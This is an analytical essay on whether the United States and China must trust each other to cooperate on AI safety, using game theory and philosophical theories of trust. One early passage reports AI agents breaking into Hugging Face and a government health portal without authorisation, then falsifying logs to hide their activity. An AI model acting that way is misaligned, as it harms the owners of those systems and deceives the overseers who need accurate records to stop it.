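# Whether Rivals Must Trust Each Other to Cooperate on AI Safety

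## The dispute and the game-theory terms it uses

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and observers disagree about whether the two governments must trust each other before they can cooperate on AI safety. Some think a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe is enough, while others think the governments will agree on nothing of substance until they trust each other. The news report *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes analysts on both sides.

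The question matters now because the US and Chinese governments both speak of losing control of AI while competing over it. In June 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 10 November he told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, at a meeting in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, according to the official Chinese account (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned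 at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He also said of the technology that "we have to watch it" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*; "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI).

Leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they believe, but some signs suggest that the Chinese worry is real and fairly new. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that four people who attended talks between the two governments in 2024 recalled the Chinese delegation treating runaway AI as an academic matter. By September 2026, China's spy chief had warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An unnamed US official thought the article accurately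 reflected private thinking in Xi's government, according to *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), though this is an official of one government describing the private thoughts of another. Later that month, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the subject, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

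### Frontier AI, loss of control and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A California State Assembly document describes frontier models as advanced AI that can perform a broad range of functions, unlike software that makes one kind of prediction or decision.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Companies are already releasing technologies that can evade human control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*.

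Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, has grown very fast. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites forecasts that by 2030 developers will be able to train models with 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model for most of 2023, even allowing for limits on energy, data and chip manufacturing.

In a recent example of the danger, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) The agents then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting carried in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. People discovered the intrusion and could still act, so this was not a full loss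 of control. The falsified logs are the more worrying part, because developers cannot stop activity that is hidden from them.

Such an incident can cross borders. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in the United States or China would be a likely reason for the two governments to alert each other.

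### Restraint and racing as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Both sides of the dispute over trust use its terms, often loosely, so this section defines them carefully.

Take two players, the United States and China, and give each a choice between two courses. One is restraint: slowing, limiting or pausing dangerous AI development. The other is racing: developing as fast as possible at the expense of safety. Game theorists usually call the first kind of choice cooperating and the second defecting. Two choices on each side make four possible outcomes, and four letters stand for what an outcome is worth to a player:

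- T (for "temptation") is the payoff from racing alone, while the rival holds back;
- R ("reward") is the payoff when both hold back;
- P ("punishment") is the payoff when both race;
- S ("sucker's payoff") is the payoff from holding back alone, while the rival races.

In each cell of the table, the first letter is the payoff to the United States and the second the payoff to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
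|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **United States races** | T, S | P, P |

A payoff is a number that measures how much a government prefers an outcome after considering everything, including security, wealth, prestige and the risk of catastrophe. If American leaders care what happens to people in China, their payoffs already reflect that concern. For most purposes, only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

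The table simplifies a good deal. Each government chooses once, without first seeing the other's choice. The table also treats each government as a single decision-maker, though the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's own team was divided in September 2026 over whether to negotiate with China at all. Both governments have the same four payoffs, so theorists call the game symmetric.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, explains why symmetry is useful. There are 144 strategically distinct games in which two players each have two choices and strictly rank the four outcomes, but only 12 of them are symmetric. Symmetry also separates the question of whether to cooperate from differences in the players' power or information. However, it makes the games somewhat less realistic. Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind the United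 States at the cutting edge, and a country that is behind may value a mutual halt differently from the country in front.

Three definitions are needed to work with the table.

A player's best reply to a given choice by the rival is the choice that gives it the higher payoff. The United States finds its best replies by comparing its payoffs within each column. If China holds back, the United States gets R by holding back too and T by racing. If China races, the United States gets S by holding back and P by racing. Comparing R with T and S with P determines a player's best replies in any game of this form.

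A dominant choice is a best reply no matter what the rival does, so a player that has one can choose without knowing the rival's plans. Many games have no dominant choice.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for both players.

### The prisoner's dilemma

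Suppose each government would most like to race alone (T), then for both sides to hold back (R), then for both to race (P), and would least like to hold back alone (S). This order, T > R > P > S, defines the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

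For example, the payoffs could be T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, which makes it the dominant choice. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for China, and the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each government then gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

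Cobben and colleagues put such a ranking into words in one of their scenarios. In it, the defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with the country's main rival over limits on autonomous weapons.

- If the minister accelerates while the rival respects the limits, the state gains a decisive edge in the air and prestige abroad. This is the minister's best outcome (T).
- If both sides accept and enforce the limits, they keep rough military parity and run less risk of accidental escalation (R).
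- If both accelerate, they pour money into an arms race and live with the constant risk of misfires and miscalculation (P).
- If the minister accepts the limits while the rival quietly accelerates, the rival gains regional dominance and the minister takes the blame. This is by far the worst case (S).

The scenario shows that players in a prisoner's dilemma need not be reckless or malicious. The minister knows that mutual limits are better than an arms race, but would still gain by breaking them. An AI model wrote the scenario to fit the game, so it is not evidence of what real ministers want.

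A promise alone does not help. Even if the minister believes the rival's promise to hold back, racing still has a payoff of 4 and restraint 3. The minister's better choice can change only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty for cheating, or if the rules change, as when the players meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened last time.

### The stag hunt

If each government instead ranks R above T, so that it would rather see both sides hold back than race ahead alone, the order becomes R > T > P > S. This is the stag hunt, also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

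If the payoffs are instead R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, each government does best by matching its rival, so neither has a dominant choice. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing.

There are now two equilibria. When both governments hold back, one that switched to racing would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. When both race, one that stopped on its own would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either government would gain by matching the other. (There is also an equilibrium in which both players choose at random with particular odds, but it matters little for the dispute over trust.) Both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but neither can move the pair from racing to restraint by acting alone, and the first to try gets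 the worst payoff in the table.

In the weapons scenario, one change to the minister's preferences would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the minister feared the state's own autonomous drones enough to prefer parity under mutual limits to a decisive edge without those limits, R would exceed T.

The difference is hard to see from outside because much of what the two governments say in public fits either game. When Bessent calls a Chinese lead the biggest risk, or when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that such a lead would pose "grave danger" (a line that Lim and Kok quote), they are describing how bad it would be to fall behind, and that outcome (S) is the worst one in both games. When Xi and Bessent talk of keeping AI under human control, they suggest that mutual restraint (R) would be better than mutual racing (P), which is also the order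 in both games. The games differ in whether a government would take a lead over its rival if it could, and a government that would do so has an obvious reason to deny it.

The work Cobben and colleagues did to build their scenarios supports the same conclusion. They began with 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks and had an AI model sort them by the games that might plausibly describe them. Of these, 604 involved a real strategic interaction between several parties, and those fitted about three games each on average. The model was told to be inclusive, which raises that figure. But once the scenarios stated how the players ranked the outcomes, two human readers, working separately and without seeing any payoff numbers, agreed on the category of 26 out of 30. So people can agree fairly well on which game a scenario describes when they know the players' preferences, which a bare description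 of a risk seldom includes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government doesn't need to predict what its rival will do, because racing is its best choice either way. Certainty that the rival will hold back only raises its payoff from racing. In the stag hunt, a government's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The United States does best by holding back if it is sure China will hold back, and by racing if it is sure China will race. Between those two certainties, there is a level of confidence at which its best choice switches. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome can therefore end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects the other to do.

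## What it means for one rival to trust another

An American official who says "we can't trust China" might mean that the Chinese government wishes the United States harm. The official might also mean that Beijing would cheat on an agreement if it saw an advantage, that it will probably break the particular agreement under discussion, or that it couldn't make Chinese companies comply even if it tried. One of these can be true of a government when the others are not. They also call for different remedies, since inspectors can catch cheating but can't do much about ill will.

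Chinese and American officials may mean different things by "trust." *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) contrasts a Western habit of treating trust as something built gradually through rules and transparency with a Chinese habit of treating it as a precondition for cooperation. Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic at present, but also writes that the real issue is whether the two countries trust each other to act with restraint. The two remarks are consistent if "trust" means a broad belief about the rival's intentions in the first and a narrower expectation about its conduct in the second.

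### Goodwill and mere reliance

Most philosophers think that trusting people involves more than relying on them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that it also involves counting on their goodwill toward us. If we count only on their habits, their fear or some other motive they could have while wishing us ill, we are merely relying on them.

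Her best-known example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had overslept one day, he might have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he wasn't keeping regular hours for their sake. She also describes shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food at their local shop. They may have no choice but to keep buying food there, and may count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They still rely on the people around them but no longer trust them.

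Baier initially defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. So a person who trusts must leave the other party a real chance to do harm, without expecting the other party to take it. A government that removes every opportunity for its rival to cheat isn't trusting that rival, even if the agreement works well.

The goodwill can be slight. We trust even declared enemies, she writes, not to fire when we lay down our arms and put out a white flag. She also describes trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Washington might trust Beijing to pass on a warning about a runaway AI agent, for instance, but not trust it with the design of an American model. Such trust usually gives B some discretion in looking after C. An AI agreement that banned "dangerous" training without saying exactly what counts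 would give each government this discretion, and each would have to apply the word in good faith.

Enough goodwill would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because American leaders who cared about harm to people in China would prefer mutual restraint (R) to racing alone (T). But a government that fears its own machines, as in the weapons scenario, can have the same preference without any goodwill.

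### Interests and motives

Unlike Baier, who based trust on goodwill, the political scientist Russell Hardin based it on interest. His *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), in a passage reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *Hardin 2002*, describes trust as "encapsulated interest". On this account, I trust you when I expect you to look after my interests because you want our relationship to last, which makes my interests part of yours.

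Two rivals can share an interest without either encapsulating the other's. If the United States and China both fear a runaway AI, they share an interest in preventing one. But China would encapsulate American interests only if it refrained from cheating partly to preserve a relationship with the United States that it valued. That motive weakens when the relationship looks likely to end or stop mattering. A decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to dominate the rival, would make the rival's continued cooperation much less valuable to the leader, so Hardin's kind of trust could fail when there was most to gain from cheating.

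Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who wrote *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as a belief that it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation" (quoted in E-IR). This kind of trust, which we can call trust in motives, requires neither goodwill nor a relationship. In terms of the payoff table, the United States trusts China to the extent that it thinks China ranks R above T, as players do in a stag hunt. China's reasons for its ranking don't matter. It might fear losing control of AI, or it might simply find racing too expensive. Kydd also modeled how a state can increase another's trust by making gestures that require sacrifice.

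Penalties make this definition harder to apply because payoffs include any punishment for cheating. In the numerical example of the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 1.5 that was certain to follow cheating would cut T from 4 to 2.5, below R at 3. A government that would otherwise prefer to cheat would then rank the outcomes as in a stag hunt, but few people would say that it had become trustworthy. To keep motives separate from incentives, trust in motives has to concern how the rival would rank the outcomes if cheating carried no penalty. Kydd himself argues that trust plays no part where only the fear of punishment sustains cooperation.

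### Confidence in compliance, and competence

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed a thinner definition, which *The practice of trust* quotes. For Gambetta, we trust people when we think it probable enough that they will do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them. Their reasons don't matter. Applied to a treaty, this is confidence in compliance, or how likely one side thinks the other is to keep the agreement. By this standard, a jailer trusts a chained prisoner not to leave. That sounds odd, but in the stag hunt this probability determines a government's best choice.

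Good intentions don't guarantee compliance. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier included a belief in the other's competence alongside the belief in goodwill. Between people, competence usually means skill, as when a patient trusts a surgeon. Between governments that have promised restraint, it mostly means the ability to make their own companies, laboratories and agencies comply. D'Cruz (2020) observes that doubts about competence may be confined to one area of expertise. The United States could doubt China's control over its AI laboratories without doubting its control over its missiles.

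Simple arithmetic shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose American officials estimate four probabilities:

- q, that China prefers mutual restraint to racing alone (trust in motives);
- a, that China chooses to hold back if it does have that preference;
- b, that China chooses to hold back if it would rather race alone;
- k, that Chinese companies and agencies obey once their government has chosen to hold back (trust in competence).

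If k is the same whatever China's motives, American confidence in Chinese compliance is

k × [q × a + (1 − q) × b].

The value of a may be below 1, because a government with stag-hunt preferences will still race if it expects its rival to race. The value of b depends on inspections and penalties. Suppose Washington distrusts China's motives (q = 0.2), expects inspections to make China comply whatever its motives (a = b = 0.9), and has no doubt about Beijing's control (k = 1). Its confidence is then 0.9. Without inspections, b might fall to 0.1 and confidence to 0.26. If q and a are both 1 but k is only 0.4, confidence is 0.4. These invented numbers illustrate that a government's confidence in a rival can be high even if it distrusts the rival's motives, or low even if it trusts them completely.

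### Whether institutions can do the work of trust

*Cooperation Without Trust?* (Cook, Hardin and Levi, 2005) argues that people can cooperate without trust, because institutions and incentives often produce the cooperation that others credit to trust. In a small community, people keep agreements because they worry about their reputations. Business partners can trade without trusting each other if the state enforces their contracts, and an employer who monitors workers can give them great responsibility without necessarily trusting them. The book adds that distrust may even help, because it leads people to reduce their risks and build better institutions, as when the American founders' distrust of government led them to create checks and balances.

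In the formula, the thesis is that b can be high even when q is low. Its scope depends on the definition of trust. Cook and colleagues define trust as a relation between particular people, so they can say that a court makes it unnecessary. By Gambetta's definition, the court would create trust by making each partner more likely to pay. The two sides could agree about everything the court does and still disagree about what to call trust.

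A bigger difficulty for US–China relations is that many of the examples have a government in the background, and no government stands above the United States and China. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later volume from the same research programme, credits David Hume and James Madison with the view that government is the main source of such institutions in complex societies. A closer parallel in the volume is the medieval Maghribi traders, who did business over long distances under rules they developed themselves. A trader who betrayed the others was likely to lose friends and status as well as income, whereas rival governments can threaten each other's income but have far fewer friendships to lose.

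Keeping the institution itself going looks like another problem of cooperation. Labaree (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, reposts an essay arguing that a well-designed institution replaces a hard problem of cooperation with an easier one. In Lie-Panis's model, people make small contributions to an institution, which then gives them strong reasons to behave well toward each other. If the contributions are small enough, concern for reputation is enough to keep people contributing. For the United States and China, the contribution would include paying for inspectors and letting them in, and opening a leading AI laboratory to people who report to a rival may not be a small contribution.

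Some scholars in the programme do consider trust important. In *Whom Can We Trust?*, James Walker and Elinor Ostrom review experiments on shared resources and public goods, and conclude that lasting cooperation requires trust and reciprocity. They also warn that incentives designed by governments or markets sometimes get in the way.

### What relations between leaders add

In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler objects that incentives only work on leaders who read them correctly. Leaders who see another state as an enemy tend to explain away its peaceful gestures. A common answer is that a gesture is believable when the sender sacrifices something to make it, but Wheeler replies that whether it counts as a sacrifice depends on how the other side perceives it. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* supports part of his argument, finding that states with compatible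 preferences often fail to cooperate because policymakers misjudge each other's motives.

Wheeler thinks leaders can overcome this by meeting. Each must first be able to see that the other may be acting out of fear, and that his own country may have caused it. Meeting face to face can then produce what Wheeler calls bonding trust, in which each leader comes to value the other's security. When this trust is complete, the leaders stop calculating the risk of betrayal, whereas in what he calls calculative trust they keep weighing it.

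In *Roundtable XI-4*, Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) debated Wheeler's book with him, and the discussion showed that the evidence for his full theory is thin. Only one of his three cases, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's dealings with Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, led to both trust and agreement. Janice Gross Stein offered a counterexample. The Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely when Sadat visited Israel in 1977, but two years of hard bargaining produced a peace that has lasted for decades. Wheeler replied that Begin had not seen the visit as proof of peaceful intent, and that a treaty took American mediation. With this reply he defends his account of how leaders interpret signals, but concedes that enemies can make a lasting peace without bonding.

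Judging by what leaders say, bonding isn't enough by itself either. Donald Trump and North Korean leader Kim Jong-un both professed trust after meeting in Singapore in 2018, but their next summit failed. Wheeler suggested that one or both might have been faking that trust, possibly to lull the other into concessions.

A more modest version of his argument holds up better. He told his critics that bonding can exist alongside calculation. Bush, for example, left a 1989 summit in Malta with a good opinion of Gorbachev but worried in the following months about whether Gorbachev would keep his word to avoid violence in the Baltic republics. Meetings may help leaders judge a rival's motives more accurately, which penalties cannot do. But leaders leave office. Global Policy's *Book Review* of *Trusting Enemies* points out that the Obama administration reached a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015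 and the Trump administration withdrew from it. Trump and Xi Jinping's opinions of each other will not bind their successors.

### A hostage exchange, a watched state and a government without control

Suppose two enemies each hold some of the other's people and agree to release them at the same moment on a bridge. Neither side relies on the other's goodwill. Baier makes a similar point about a kidnapper, who depends on how other people will react without trusting them. The enemies also lack trust in each other's motives, since each might well prefer to recover its own people and keep the other's. They lack trust in Hardin's sense too, unless they value their dealings enough to want more exchanges. They do have confidence in compliance, because a simultaneous release leaves little to gain by cheating. They also need trust in competence, since one undisciplined guard who opens fire can wreck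 the exchange. By contrast, soldiers who surrender under a white flag can no longer shoot back, so they may have to depend on a little goodwill from the enemy.

A state may keep an arms agreement only because inspectors are watching. Its rival is then confident that the state can and will comply, but has no reason to believe in its goodwill or motives. It is unclear whether this counts as trust under Hardin's definition. If the state fears sanctions, it is merely deterred. If it fears losing a relationship it values, it has to some degree encapsulated its rival's interests, even though it would cheat if nobody could see. Either way, the rival has to trust the inspectors while they stay, and would lose much of its confidence if they left, as in the fall from 0.9 to 0.26.

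The reverse is true of a well-meaning government that loses control of its laboratories. Its rival may be right to believe in its goodwill, its interest in the relationship and its preference for mutual restraint, but would be wrong to expect compliance. Similarly, in another of Wheeler's cases, Prime Ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan came to trust each other's intentions after meeting in Lahore, but Pakistan's military leaders then sabotaged the effort. With AI, software as well as generals could act against a government's wishes. A government's promise not to attack computer networks would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

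Penalties achieve little against a government that has already done all it can, and technical help might achieve more. But from abroad, a government that has lost control looks much like one that chose not to act, and a government that meant to cheat could use loss of control as an excuse. A rival that at first doubted only the government's competence could therefore come to doubt its motives too.

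### What "trust is not needed" can deny

| Sense of trust | Could cooperation do without it? |
|---|---|
| Reliance on goodwill | Yes. Enemies can exchange hostages without it. |
| Encapsulated interest | Yes, if something other than the relationship makes cheating unattractive. |
| A bond between leaders | Yes. Egypt and Israel made peace without one. |
| Trust in motives | Yes, but only if monitoring and penalties would restrain a rival that wants to cheat. |
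| Trust in competence | Not if the agreement depends on a government controlling its own companies and agencies. |
| Confidence in compliance | Not unless restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. |

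## Two positions: shared interest is enough, or trust must come first

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that rivals need a shared interest but not trust, under the heading "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, published the report shortly before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in September 2026. To "pace the frontier" is to slow the improvement of the most capable AI systems so that safety work can keep up. The report argues that both governments need only understand how bad it would be to lose control of frontier AI to have serious talks about pacing.

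They claim this only for talks. They didn't expect a treaty from the September meeting, and write that neither government has to agree to a pause. They asked for an emergency line between the two capitals, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, a regular working group, a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on how to control AI, and a statement from the two presidents. None of these would by itself slow any company's work, so the report gives little support to the idea that self-interest alone could sustain a limit on AI.

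Thomas Greminger, the diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is about as cautious. In the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he writes that seeing the same threat "may be sufficient" to get two rival governments talking. He wants states to agree on what counts as an extreme risk and on minimum safeguards, without heavy regulation.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, goes further and predicts that countries will work together to stop AI from taking over. In a talk in Sweden, reported in Shapiro's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said they would do so because "all of the countries don't want that to happen". He expected no such cooperation on autonomous weapons, which he said all the major arms suppliers were making.

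All three appeal to self-preservation, which requires no goodwill. The Center for American Progress describes the Chinese Communist Party's likely motive as a "cold-blooded calculation", because a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's rule. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) see an opportunity for cooperation in Donald Trump's taste for deals based on shared interests rather than shared values.

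### The argument from shared interest

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step, but the strong version, which ends in restraint and not just talks, would go roughly like this:

1. Both governments consider an AI catastrophe the worst possible outcome.
2. Both think racing makes it more likely.
3. Each can lower the risk by holding back.
4. To each, avoiding the catastrophe matters more than anything it could gain by winning the race.
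5. Therefore both will hold back.

Both governments probably dread a catastrophe, at least if the word means human extinction. Brundage and Werner call the shared interest in survival obvious. But officials also use words like "catastrophe" and "loss of control" for much smaller events, and the Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, on the many definitions of "loss of control" in use in China. Either government may also fear other outcomes as much as a runaway AI. For the leaders of a one-party state, losing power may be as bad as almost anything else. Brundage and Werner warn that if those leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might respond with anything from cutting corners on safety to declaring war.

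The belief that racing is dangerous is less widely shared. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have rational reasons to keep pushing ahead "absent very strong evidence of danger", because the technology has so much economic and military value. By September 2026 he thought the evidence was strong enough to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Trump had heard about the same events but opposed slowing down because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If two Americans can draw opposite conclusions from the same events, the American and Chinese governments may well do so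 too.

There are signs of a similar gap between companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of China's 13 leading AI laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and lobbies for tighter limits on their access to chips, so it has reason to present them unfavourably. It also acknowledges that more and more researchers there worry about safety.

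Greminger and the Center for American Progress partly allow for this problem. Greminger writes of a shared *perception* of threat, and the center says cooperation depends on both sides grasping the danger. It suggests opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and letting the Chinese delegation ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that the way to influence China is "just to honestly show what we're observing".

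But Chinese officials would have to believe what they were shown, and they may suspect a country that is ahead of exaggerating a danger to keep its lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. A briefing about an American company's own embarrassing failure is harder to dismiss this way than a general warning, and that may be the best argument for Toner's approach.

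The premise about the value of winning has a different weakness. Even a government that ranks catastrophe as the worst outcome has to choose between two courses of action, each with some chance of catastrophe, of leading and of being dominated. It may accept a slightly higher chance of catastrophe in return for a much lower chance of being dominated. People who are late for work make a similar trade when they drive faster, even though nearly all of them would rather be late than die on the road.

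The premise also leaves out the fear of losing. A government with no wish to dominate anyone could still race, even if it cares more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning, because it thinks its rival would use a lead to dominate it.

### Wanting the same outcome but different policies

Two governments share an interest in an outcome if both prefer it to the alternatives. They share an interest in a policy only if they also want the same people to take the same steps. The premises above concern an outcome, avoiding an AI catastrophe, but the conclusion that both governments will hold back concerns a policy. Each government could accept every premise and still want the other to do most of the holding back.

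Economists call this problem free-riding. If American companies slow down, the risk of a runaway AI falls for people in both China and the United States, but only the United States gives up part of its lead. China benefits whether or not it slows down too.

The Center for American Progress supplies an example, apparently without meaning to. In its view, the Chinese leadership probably believes it has its own laboratories under control, and most fears that an American company will rush out a dangerous model under pressure from competitors and investors. The Center offers this as a reason for Beijing to join talks, and it is one, but a government with that belief would join them to ask for American restraint. A post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions for the talks, demanded that the United States first prove its rules worked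 on its own companies. Scott Bessent's remark that America cannot pause because China won't put the responsibility on China in the same way.

Hinton's exception for autonomous weapons shows the same distinction. Every military wants such weapons for itself but not for its enemies, so there is no common outcome to aim at, whereas no country wants AI to take over anywhere. Hinton's prediction is less certain because both dangers come from the same technology. The companies building more capable AI for profit or national advantage are also the ones that might lose control of it, so governments can't simply compete over weapons and cooperate on the rest. Brundage and Werner say that American and Chinese interests coincide at the extremes and diverge in between, over relative gains and the distribution of power. A limit on frontier AI affects both the shared interests and the competing ones.

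Amodei's position is a good test, because few people in the industry have argued more publicly for slowing down. He shares the outcome that the argument starts from. He also believes that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. His plan has three steps:

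- independent evaluators working inside each frontier company;
- coordination among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with attention to the difficulty of checking compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the last step as coordinating with China on safety while keeping American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips.

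This may look prudent in Washington, but in Beijing it can look like a request to help with safety while accepting permanent second place. Anthropic's stated reasons are that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper precautions, and that talks with China about safety go best when the United States is far ahead. The first point is plausible, but the second makes an American lead a condition of good cooperation. China has no reason to want that condition met, so a Chinese official could agree with Amodei about every danger of runaway AI and still reject his policy.

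Some policies avoid this problem. The Center for American Progress argues that methods for keeping AI under control give their inventor no lasting competitive advantage, because a country that keeps its best method secret only makes it more likely that somebody else builds a system nobody can control. The United States could therefore benefit from publishing such a method even if China published nothing in return. A more speculative case comes from GZERO Media's (2025) summary of an interview with Hinton, who would like scientists to give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for people. If researchers in either country learned how, both countries would have reason to use the method. In cases like these, each side wants to take the step and wants the other to take it too. A country that slows down, by contrast, loses part of its position.

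### The case against racing

Someone who believes that shared interest is enough could accept all this and reply that governments have misjudged what racing would bring them. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the most careful version of this reply in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that it is in nobody's self-interest, including the likely winner's, to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They leave aside whether an American victory would be better for the world. For much of the paper, they grant their opponents' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it first gives a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

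They first argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Supporters often say that technical research will make AGI safe, and that this research requires studying ever more capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get only half as long with the models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a developer cannot stop after a failed test without losing the race.

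This kind of research would not remove the other dangers. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power, or a country losing the race might start a war to stop the other side from finishing. Rapid change could overwhelm institutions one after another, and competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. The winner of the race would still face most of these dangers.

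The philosophers then question the racing view's assumption that the first country to reach AGI wins. If capabilities grow fairly smoothly, a country one step ahead may not be able to dominate its rival. It might need a lead of many steps, and the rival could close that gap by stealing the leading model, since companies cannot currently keep out the most determined state hackers. The rival could also sabotage the project before it was finished. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the leader's advantage might grow fast, but so would the chance that the leader lost control of the system, and nobody gains a decisive advantage from a system they don't control. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) raises the same difficulty, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

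Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing the payoffs in the race one step at a time. As before, T is the payoff from racing alone, R from mutual restraint, P from a mutual race and S from holding back alone.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than it seems | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
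| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Making a mutual race more dangerous leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because T is still higher than R, and P is still higher than S. This weakens the argument from shared interest, which relies heavily on the danger. However, the philosophers set aside the possibility that extinction would be far worse than domination by a rival, which would lower P further.

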